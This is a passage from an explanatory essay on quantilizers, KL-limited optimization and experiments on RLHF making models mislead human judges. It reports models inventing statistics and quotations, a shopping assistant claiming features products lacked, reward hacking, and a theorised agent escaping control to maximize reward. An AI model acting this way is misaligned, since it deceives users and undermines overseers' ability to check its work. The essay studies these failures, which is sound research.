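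This matters only if a near-maximal score is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can get the most reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward to the maximum.

More training data helps very little. As the data covers more of the simple events, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, which increases K(E). But that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

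The theorem is about KL limits and applies only partly to quantilizers. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, so its KL divergence from the base is at most log(1/q). At q = 0.01, this bound is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. A quantilizer therefore satisfies any KL limit above this bound, but the existence of a dangerous policy within that limit doesn't mean the quantilizer will adopt it.

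The theorem's proof also shows that π makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as it is under the imitator. A quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ has the same cap, and a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under its cap. So a quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action will also get a near-maximal score if q is 2^−Δ or smaller.

With Δ at 20 bits, that requires a q of about one in a million. At q = 0.01, selection could raise a one-in-a-million share to at most one in ten thousand. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the share before selection, and a real imitator's could be larger.

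The protection is much weaker if the quantilizer chooses one step at a time, because the caps multiply. With q = 0.5 at every step, a particular sequence of 20 steps can become about a million times as likely.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. In a simulated conversation, their agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments).

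Mixtral was also the base model against which the agent's divergence was measured. The usual fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, because it either had no effect or kept the agent from learning anything. The experimenters therefore gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral rating of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent used nearly all of it on the same switch but only partly succeeded.

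The experimenters then doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence is low.

A budget of 10 corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologizing for being a bother. If they are right, the agent is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's copy of it. They are estimating, because they couldn't measure how likely a human teacher is to behave this way.

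The experiment shows that an optimizer can exploit an imitator's willingness to continue a simple pattern. It doesn't show that high-scoring strategies tend to be simple, which the theory requires, because silence is simple regardless of its score. The KL budgets are also large compared with an ordinary quantilizer's. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1 in 22,000 to reach a KL divergence of 10, and about 1 in 485 million to reach 20.

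The result is fairly encouraging for plausibility audits, because the silent teacher is easy to spot. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teacher to the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time and to the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time. A reader of a forum post about Cohen and colleagues' paper suspected that such outputs would look odd in a high-level summary too. An audit would probably have found nothing in Mixtral's ordinary outputs but would have found the problem almost immediately in the agent's. The score rewarded cheerful or neutral replies, while a judge reading the conversation would look for a sensible lesson.

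### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the base, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

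In this invented example, two equally plausible models disagree about whether a person would ever delete a file.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If Model A is correct, the Bayesian imitator deletes the file 5% of the time, even though the person never would. The cautious imitator never deletes it on its own, but it must ask for help 10% of the time.

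A model counts as plausible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Lowering the parameter α admits more models, which makes the imitator safer but increases the number of requests. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose any particular action itself. A quantilizer built on this imitator is then at most 1/q times as likely as the people themselves to take any particular action. In the opening example, the maximum probability of the harmful action falls back from 1% to 0.01%.

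Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method in a simulation of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it requested help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it requested help on roughly 4% of those.

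They also prove that the probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all future steps is finite. The proven limit on that sum is too large to be useful in practice, since it exceeds 10^42 for the travel agent. The simulation is also favourable to the method because the true agent was one of the models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard assuming this as a main weakness, since no computer model of a real person will be exactly right.

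Nobody yet knows how to build a faithful version for a modern language model. Training several models and comparing them might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Even a working version would need people available to answer its requests.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes a related but more practical method. It takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe. The procedure draws an output from one of the k models, chosen at random. The probability of accepting that output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If the procedure accepts nothing within a set number of rounds, it abstains. With three models and s = 2, it never accepts an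 output that only one model could produce. But if all three models have copied the same human mistake, they will give it similar probabilities and the procedure will accept it.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a reward-maximizing agent rather than an imitator. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations in which it can't rule out such a loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted reward falls too low. They prove that when the agent chooses its own actions, it never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The mentors only have to know a safe action, whereas a plausibility judge has to recognize dangerous ones. Like the cautious imitator, the design is theoretical and is based on an ideal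 reasoner that no computer can fully run.

### Training an imitator to fool a judge

Another way to remove inhuman actions is to train the imitator to fool a distinguisher, which is a judge or second model that tries to tell the imitator's outputs from human ones. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* illustrates the advantage with Sudoku. If people always solve the puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can tell them apart just by checking the solutions. Training then exposes a failure that could easily go unnoticed in a predictive model.

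But the imitator can keep any fault that the distinguisher can't detect, such as a secret message in a picture. To rule out such faults, the judge has to check for every possible difference, since missing even one could let a fault through. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) describes a mathematical version in which the training objective compares the learner with the expert on every reward function in a chosen class. The objective would not penalize a difference that none of those functions measures.

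This makes the distinguisher a poor check on the imitator. Suppose half of the outputs in a test come from people and half from a faulty imitator, and the distinguisher passes 90% of the human outputs and 20% of the imitator's. An output that passes then has an 82% chance of being human. If the developers train the imitator until 90% of its outputs pass too, the chance falls to 50%. The pass rate would be the same whether the imitator had improved or had learned to produce faults the distinguisher misses.

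Arbital considers scoring the imitator instead on how much probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This discourages hidden messages, because any probability given to them is unavailable for real human answers. The penalty is noticeable if the imitator hides a message half the time but almost zero if it does so one time in ten thousand, and selection can later magnify such rare errors.

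Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* keeps the distinguisher but changes the demonstrations. The human deliberately does the task in a way that is easy for the machine to imitate. This should leave fewer harmless differences between the human's behavior and the machine's, so the developer can use a stricter judge, though the method still depends on the judge noticing the harmful differences.

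### Quantilizers trained on human games

Carey's experiments avoid some of this problem by selecting before copying. He ranked recordings of human play by the misleading score, kept the highest-scoring fraction q and trained a network to imitate only those. Any copying errors came after the selection, so the selection couldn't multiply them.

The recordings were 901 runs of the car game, 3,835 of the hopping robot and 380 of pinball. People, including Carey and a student volunteer for the robot, produced all of them. The table shows how the conventional optimizers exploited each score.

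| Game | Misleading score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopping robot | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points |

On the hopping robot, quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation. The people whose robots leaned furthest forward also tended to play better, so selecting on the misleading score happened to select better players.

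Plain imitation did better than quantilizing at pinball, even though pinball should have been the best case for quantilizing. It was the only game that met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of performance could only be a loss. A smaller q didn't even clearly raise the score used for selection. The copying may have failed because at q = 0.01 it had only the best four or so of 380 games to learn from.

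Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The quantilizer is built from only a sample of human behaviour, and the trained network only approximates the selected part of it. Selecting the data before training the network keeps copying errors from being magnified, but it leaves less data to copy from, which can make those errors larger. The experiments measured true performance with programmed scores, so they don't show whether a human judge would have noticed the bad play.

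### More power and more danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes two ways in which stronger selection from a language model could go wrong. Someone who asks for a biologist's plan and keeps only the best of many samples may get the work of a biologist more capable than any alive, whose inventions could be correspondingly dangerous. The model may also imitate something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Both outcomes become more likely as q, the fraction of samples kept, shrinks.

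The post treats the extra power and the extra danger as inseparable, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose people produce a brilliant plan once in a thousand tries and a harmful one once in a million, and both kinds get top scores. At q = 0.01, brilliant plans rise to 10% of outputs and harmful ones to 0.01%. Both become a hundred times as common, so there are still a thousand brilliant plans for every harmful one. If the imitator instead produces harmful plans once in ten thousand tries, there are only ten brilliant plans for every harmful one, both before and after selection.

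A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than the trade-off between power and safety. That seems reasonable, since in this example the copying error raises the risk as much as the selection does, without producing any more brilliant plans.

The post also objects that stronger selection requires far more samples. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.0001 doubles the amount of selection, measured as log(1/q), but requires 10,000 samples per output instead of 100. The post concludes that a developer would probably do better to train a larger model for longer. The same commenter suggested training a new model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the sampling for every output. Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that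 what it models as ordinary work gradually improves.

But repeated rounds of selection multiply the risk. After three rounds at q = 0.1, an action can be a thousand times as likely as it was in the original imitator, even if each new model copies its training data perfectly. An audit of 30,000 clean outputs from the original imitator guarantees a failure rate below 1% after one round at q = 0.01, but only below 10% after these three rounds.

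## Experiment: human judges before and after preference training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder for people to catch. People judged a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF, and they approved many more of the wrong outputs from the model after RLHF. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Three other researchers later found serious faults in how the model was trained.

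Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues had trained the model to imitate existing arguments or programs. The experiment therefore compares audits of this imitator before and after it was optimized for approval.

### True reward, human reward and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards for an output. The true reward measures what the developer wants, which here is a correct answer. The human reward is one person's verdict under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

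RLHF directly raises only the training reward. A model can exploit flaws in that reward without fooling anyone. For example, a summarizer trained on a crude word-overlap score produced barely readable summaries. The judges' verdicts aren't used in training, so the model can learn to fool the judges only if the reward has similar weaknesses. This is plausible when developers derive the reward from human ratings, but the match is far from perfect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses built to isolate particular biases, and found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

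### Tasks, models and judges

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers.

The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

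For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they started from Deepseek-Coder-7B but had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, their judges had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans' verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

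The reading judges were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of an average passage in that time. The programming judges were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model in a trial round.

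Judges rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Reading judges earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming judges earned more for being confident and right:

| Verdict on a program | Pay |
|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | $9 |
| Right, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
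| Wrong, fully confident | $1 |

Under this scheme, judges maximize their expected pay by claiming full confidence whenever they have more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as real probabilities. The scheme still rewards judges for correct verdicts.

### More approval without more correct answers

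Each experiment used 250 questions. Judges didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The table gives the results before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
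| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general reward and 18.3 on APPS.

Before preference training, judges on QuALITY already approved more than 40% of the imitator's wrong answers, and their verdicts were only slightly more accurate than chance. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their accuracy fell below chance.

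The share of all outputs that were missed errors can be calculated from the table. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every missed error twice and every correct output once, so subtracting the share of correct outputs and halving the result gives the share of missed errors. If correctness stayed exactly the same, that share rose by about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 on APPS. With the task-specific reward, judges also rejected about 5 points more correct answers, so they had not simply become more lenient.

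Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if no output became more convincing. Suppose judges accept 10% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of the wrong answers to hard ones. A model that makes the same number of errors on each has a false positive rate of 35%. If training fixes all the errors on easy questions and leaves those on hard questions unchanged, the rate rises to 60%.

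The restriction makes the test fairer, but it also leaves out one way optimization can raise the share of errors that are convincing, which is to remove the easily caught ones. The false positive rates show only that wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing. Correctness stayed flat, which suggests that training removed few errors overall.

The restriction also reduced the sample for each false positive rate to about 100 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, and kept the two groups balanced.

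Most judges made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% with the general reward (p = 0.003) and 90% on APPS (p = 0.049). By this measure, the evidence on APPS, which comes from only ten judges, is the weakest. Reduced effort doesn't explain the result either. Reading judges used the full three minutes for both models, while programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

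Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this training did not improve the explanations, which often left judges unsure. On the programming task, judges became more confident and better calibrated. These results suggest that the choice of reward caused most of the original problem, as expected from the earlier example of 10,000 answers.

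### How the wrong outputs convinced people

Both the imitator and the trained model invented evidence for their answers, but the imitator's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On one question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. In some other arguments, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that didn't support the answer, so checking that the quotations were genuine wouldn't have revealed the problem.

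The imitator also contradicted itself, sometimes arguing for one option at the start and the other at the end, which judges noticed easily. The trained model usually argued for one answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot. Wen and colleagues describe these patterns from examples and judges' comments, without counting how often each occurred.

On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the imitator's wrong programs typically failed the first one. For one problem, the imitator's program failed the judge's first test and passed none of the tests in the dataset. The trained model's program did better, passing 26.8% of the dataset's tests, but it was still wrong. It passed four of the judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct.

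The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges relied more on their own tests. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that judges usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had earlier used one to detect bad programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method and tested many settings, but on their own RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing.

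The probe may have worked on the sleeper agent because the agent's activations differed whenever the trigger was present. A model that writes a bad program while trying to write a good one may have no such signal. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model knew about its errors and concealed them.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the reading task with the general reward and got the same pattern in the automatic scores: the training reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

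A possible explanation is in the training code, which cut every story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 88% did not, so in most training examples the model could only guess. GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

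The reward model couldn't correct the guesses because it wasn't given the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Even the task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts without the stories they were about. It could learn what correct arguments tended to sound like, but it couldn't check them against the text. Since the model being trained couldn't find the right answer either, training could improve little except how persuasively it argued.

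The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code truncated the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for judges to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

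### Fixing the reading task

To repair the reading task, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't handle stories that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. The new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story.

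| Training run | Story | Training reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full for both | Rose | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Cut and hidden again | Rose | Stayed near chance |

With the full stories, the training reward and true accuracy rose together. A separate training curve shows the gain as 36% to 70%. The trained model also chose A and B about equally often. The reward had become informative enough that answering correctly was a good way to raise it.

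In the third run, Chandna and colleagues withheld the information again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy dropped back to near chance, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original run. The reward hacking had therefore not returned by their definition, which requires the training reward to rise while true accuracy falls. Their summary nevertheless attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information. The runs don't support that, because changing the model or the prompts had been enough to remove the hacking. The researchers say they lacked the computing budget to separate the effects of these two changes, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

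Their definition also misses a case that matters for an audit. When the training reward rises but accuracy stays near chance, the arguments may still be getting more convincing. That would be close to Wen and colleagues' main finding that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. Only human judges could settle whether this happened in the third run, and Chandna and colleagues didn't use any.

The rerun covered one of the three settings and tested no people. It showed that the models in the original reading experiment lacked much of the information they needed, and that the same general method can improve accuracy when models get that information. The repaired model's accuracy was 72%, so more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those answers are or whether people would judge them correctly.

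### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published a reply by Wen and colleagues alongside their criticism. Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to simulate flawed supervision and test whether the models would then deceive humans. They add that nobody prompted the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They also consider the reward model's flaws different enough from the human judges' flaws to still call the deception unintended.

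They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They grant that leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but think many others can't. They defend hiding the story from the judges by saying that real people can't check a long text in limited time either, and that earlier work on debate and consultancy with QuALITY also hid the story from judges.

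The point about hidden information is the stronger of the two. People often rate answers they have no practical way to check, and a reward model trained on such ratings would have a similar weakness. But Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier work had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Without that tool, judges would find an invented quotation as convincing as a real one.

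The point about cutting inputs is less convincing. Developers may often trim a long document, but they would usually try to avoid training a model on questions when the answer is missing from its input 88% of the time. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but the paper never explains this choice or mentions the cutting. It describes the set-up as standard practice, which is a stronger claim than the one defended in the reply.

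Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. They dispute only whether this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators supply the ratings.

### How much of the result survives

Faults in the training don't invalidate the human measurements, because they don't change what the judges saw or how they judged it. The judges didn't know which model they were seeing and had a financial reason to be accurate, yet they approved many more wrong answers after training. The experiment therefore shows that optimizing against an automatic score can produce errors that human judges miss, even though the model never had access to those judges.

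The experiment doesn't show that RLHF produces convincing but wrong outputs by default. On the reading task, the training made correct answers nearly impossible to find or reward. This criticism applies less to the programming result, but the reward there was a pair of easy tests, not a model of human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose easy tests because their judges used them, so the reward and the judges shared a blind spot rather directly.

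The size of the effect is also hard to generalize. A more capable model with better information would make fewer errors, and a judge with an hour instead of three minutes would catch more of them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the human test on a model trained with the full stories.

### Shopping assistants that know the answer

Later experiments gave the model the information it lacked in the reading task. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots based on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer and rated the conversation.

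The true score was 0 for a customer who bought nothing, −1 for one who bought a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. In the main shopping experiment, as training on customers' immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily but the true score fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did.

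The chatbot could have told the truth here, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. But the rater still couldn't check its claims, so Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and showed the rater the outcome before asking for a rating. With this hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Like the independent fact-checker in the earlier example, the rater now had information that the chatbot's words couldn't influence.

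An online study found that human participants got better objective results and were more satisfied with models trained by the hindsight method than with models trained by ordinary RLHF. This is some evidence that the benefit carries over to people, but the study compared two ways of training and didn't repeat the before-and-after test of whether people catch errors.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the same kind of shopping assistant more closely in *Machine Bullshit*. They created 1,200 scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, 1,200 in which it didn't, and 1,200 in which the assistant had no information either way. The table shows how often a Llama 3 assistant claimed the product had the feature.

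| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, 73% of the assistant's positive claims came from the scenarios in which it knew the feature was present. After training, only 39% did. Those scenarios were a third of the total, so a customer could now learn almost nothing from a positive claim.

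The assistant's claims had drifted much further from the truth than its beliefs had, so it had not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated those beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question. An auditor can therefore question the model separately and compare its answers with its sales pitch, an option that the reading task mostly lacked.

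A language model classified the claims, so these figures measure false statements, not errors that human judges missed. Liang and colleagues ran studies with 1,200 and 300 people to check their automatic classification of misleading rhetoric. The automatic labels matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, but individual people hardly agreed with one another. An audit that asked single judges to flag misleading rhetoric would therefore give erratic results, even before any optimization.

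### From RLHF to a quantilizer

Unlike RLHF, a quantilizer can make errors that judges miss at most 1/q times as often as the imitator it samples from. But these imitators already made such errors so often that the limit would give little protection.

On the reading task with the general reward, the imitator was right about 52% of the time, and judges passed 46.7% of the wrong answers they saw. If that rate holds for all its wrong answers, about 22% of its outputs were missed errors. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could raise this to 45%, and at any q below 0.22 the limit allows every output to be a missed error. For programming, where initial accuracy was about 35%, that threshold is about 0.19. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have no useful guarantee on either task.

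Its actual performance would depend on the score. Suppose it ranked the reading answers using a reward model without access to the story, and the arguments for right and wrong answers were equally persuasive. Selection would then leave accuracy unchanged but keep the most persuasive arguments for both right and wrong answers, so judges would catch fewer errors. A reward model with access to the story could instead rank the right answers higher, as apparently happened when Chandna and colleagues repaired the training.

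The two methods differ more sharply on the programming task. A correct program passes every test, including the two easiest. A quantilizer that used those two tests as its score therefore discarded wrong programs first, and its accuracy could not fall below the imitator's. RLHF has no such guarantee, and it barely improved correctness with the same score.

Suppose an imitator writes 100 programs for a problem: 35 are right, 20 are wrong but pass the two easy tests, and 45 fail at least one test. A quantilizer with q = 0.55 keeps the 55 that pass, so the share of wrong programs falls from 65% to 36%. If the judges rely on equally easy tests, the share of programs that are wrong but accepted rises from 20% to 36%. An organization whose judges audit every program accepts the same 55 either way, but with the quantilizer the judges find nothing to reject.

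## Experiment: what happens as selection gets stronger or judges get help

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, so their experiment doesn't show how much optimization it takes for approval and correctness to diverge. Measuring that requires varying the strength of selection and getting reliable verdicts at each level. Most experimenters can't afford to pay people for that many verdicts, so many of these experiments use a second model as the judge.

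### A model in the judge's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and defined its score as true quality. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model that had been trained to imitate human-written answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

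The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Its gain over the starting model depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log(d))

The constant α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n. Let u be the fraction of all outputs that score below a given output. That output is selected only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the earlier limit, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is exact when no two outputs tie.

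The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 20, the gain would be gone at about n = 9,700. The curve flattens as it nears the peak, so a developer who stopped early, at n = 4, would still get about 80% of the maximum gain.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence.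 The researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then half of any apparent gain is real, however strong the selection. The proxy overstates the gain, but the gold score never drops. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

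The gold model's scores are correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures how far the training reward diverges from the judge's scores, but not how far a judge's scores diverge from the facts. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. A real judge's ratings can also diverge from the facts, so real quality could peak before those ratings do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic.

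### Why more draws allow more error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative way of answering. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as √n × ε, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary outputs.

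The √n comes from the same fact that limits missed errors, which is that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely. The mean squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most n × ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that, √n × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the reward model could be off by as much as 0.1 on average on the outputs selected at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the limit is 1, the full range of scores, so even a reward model this good has no guaranteed accuracy on the selected outputs.

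This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does get worse at this rate. The best n balances the two parts. Ignoring logarithms, it scales as ε^(−2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to one eighth makes the best n about four times as large. The developer can't calculate the best n without knowing ε, and it may differ from prompt to prompt.

They also tested the effect on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. As n increased, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's score stayed high. This is firmer evidence than a gold model's score because accuracy is measured against an answer key.

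Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, weights each output in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A separate setting limits the largest weight, so drawing more outputs can't strengthen the selection indefinitely. For any fixed setting, their guarantee holds however many outputs the system draws. A quantilizer has a similar property because its strength depends on q, and by the argument above, its average reward-model error is at most ε/√q. The main difference is that a quantilizer raises the probability of every output above the cutoff by the same factor, while the pessimistic method barely raises the probability of those just above it.

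### Does quality have only one peak?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction whose winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, either rising and then falling or falling and then rising. If the theorem held generally, a developer who saw quality rise and then start to fall would know that more selection could never help.

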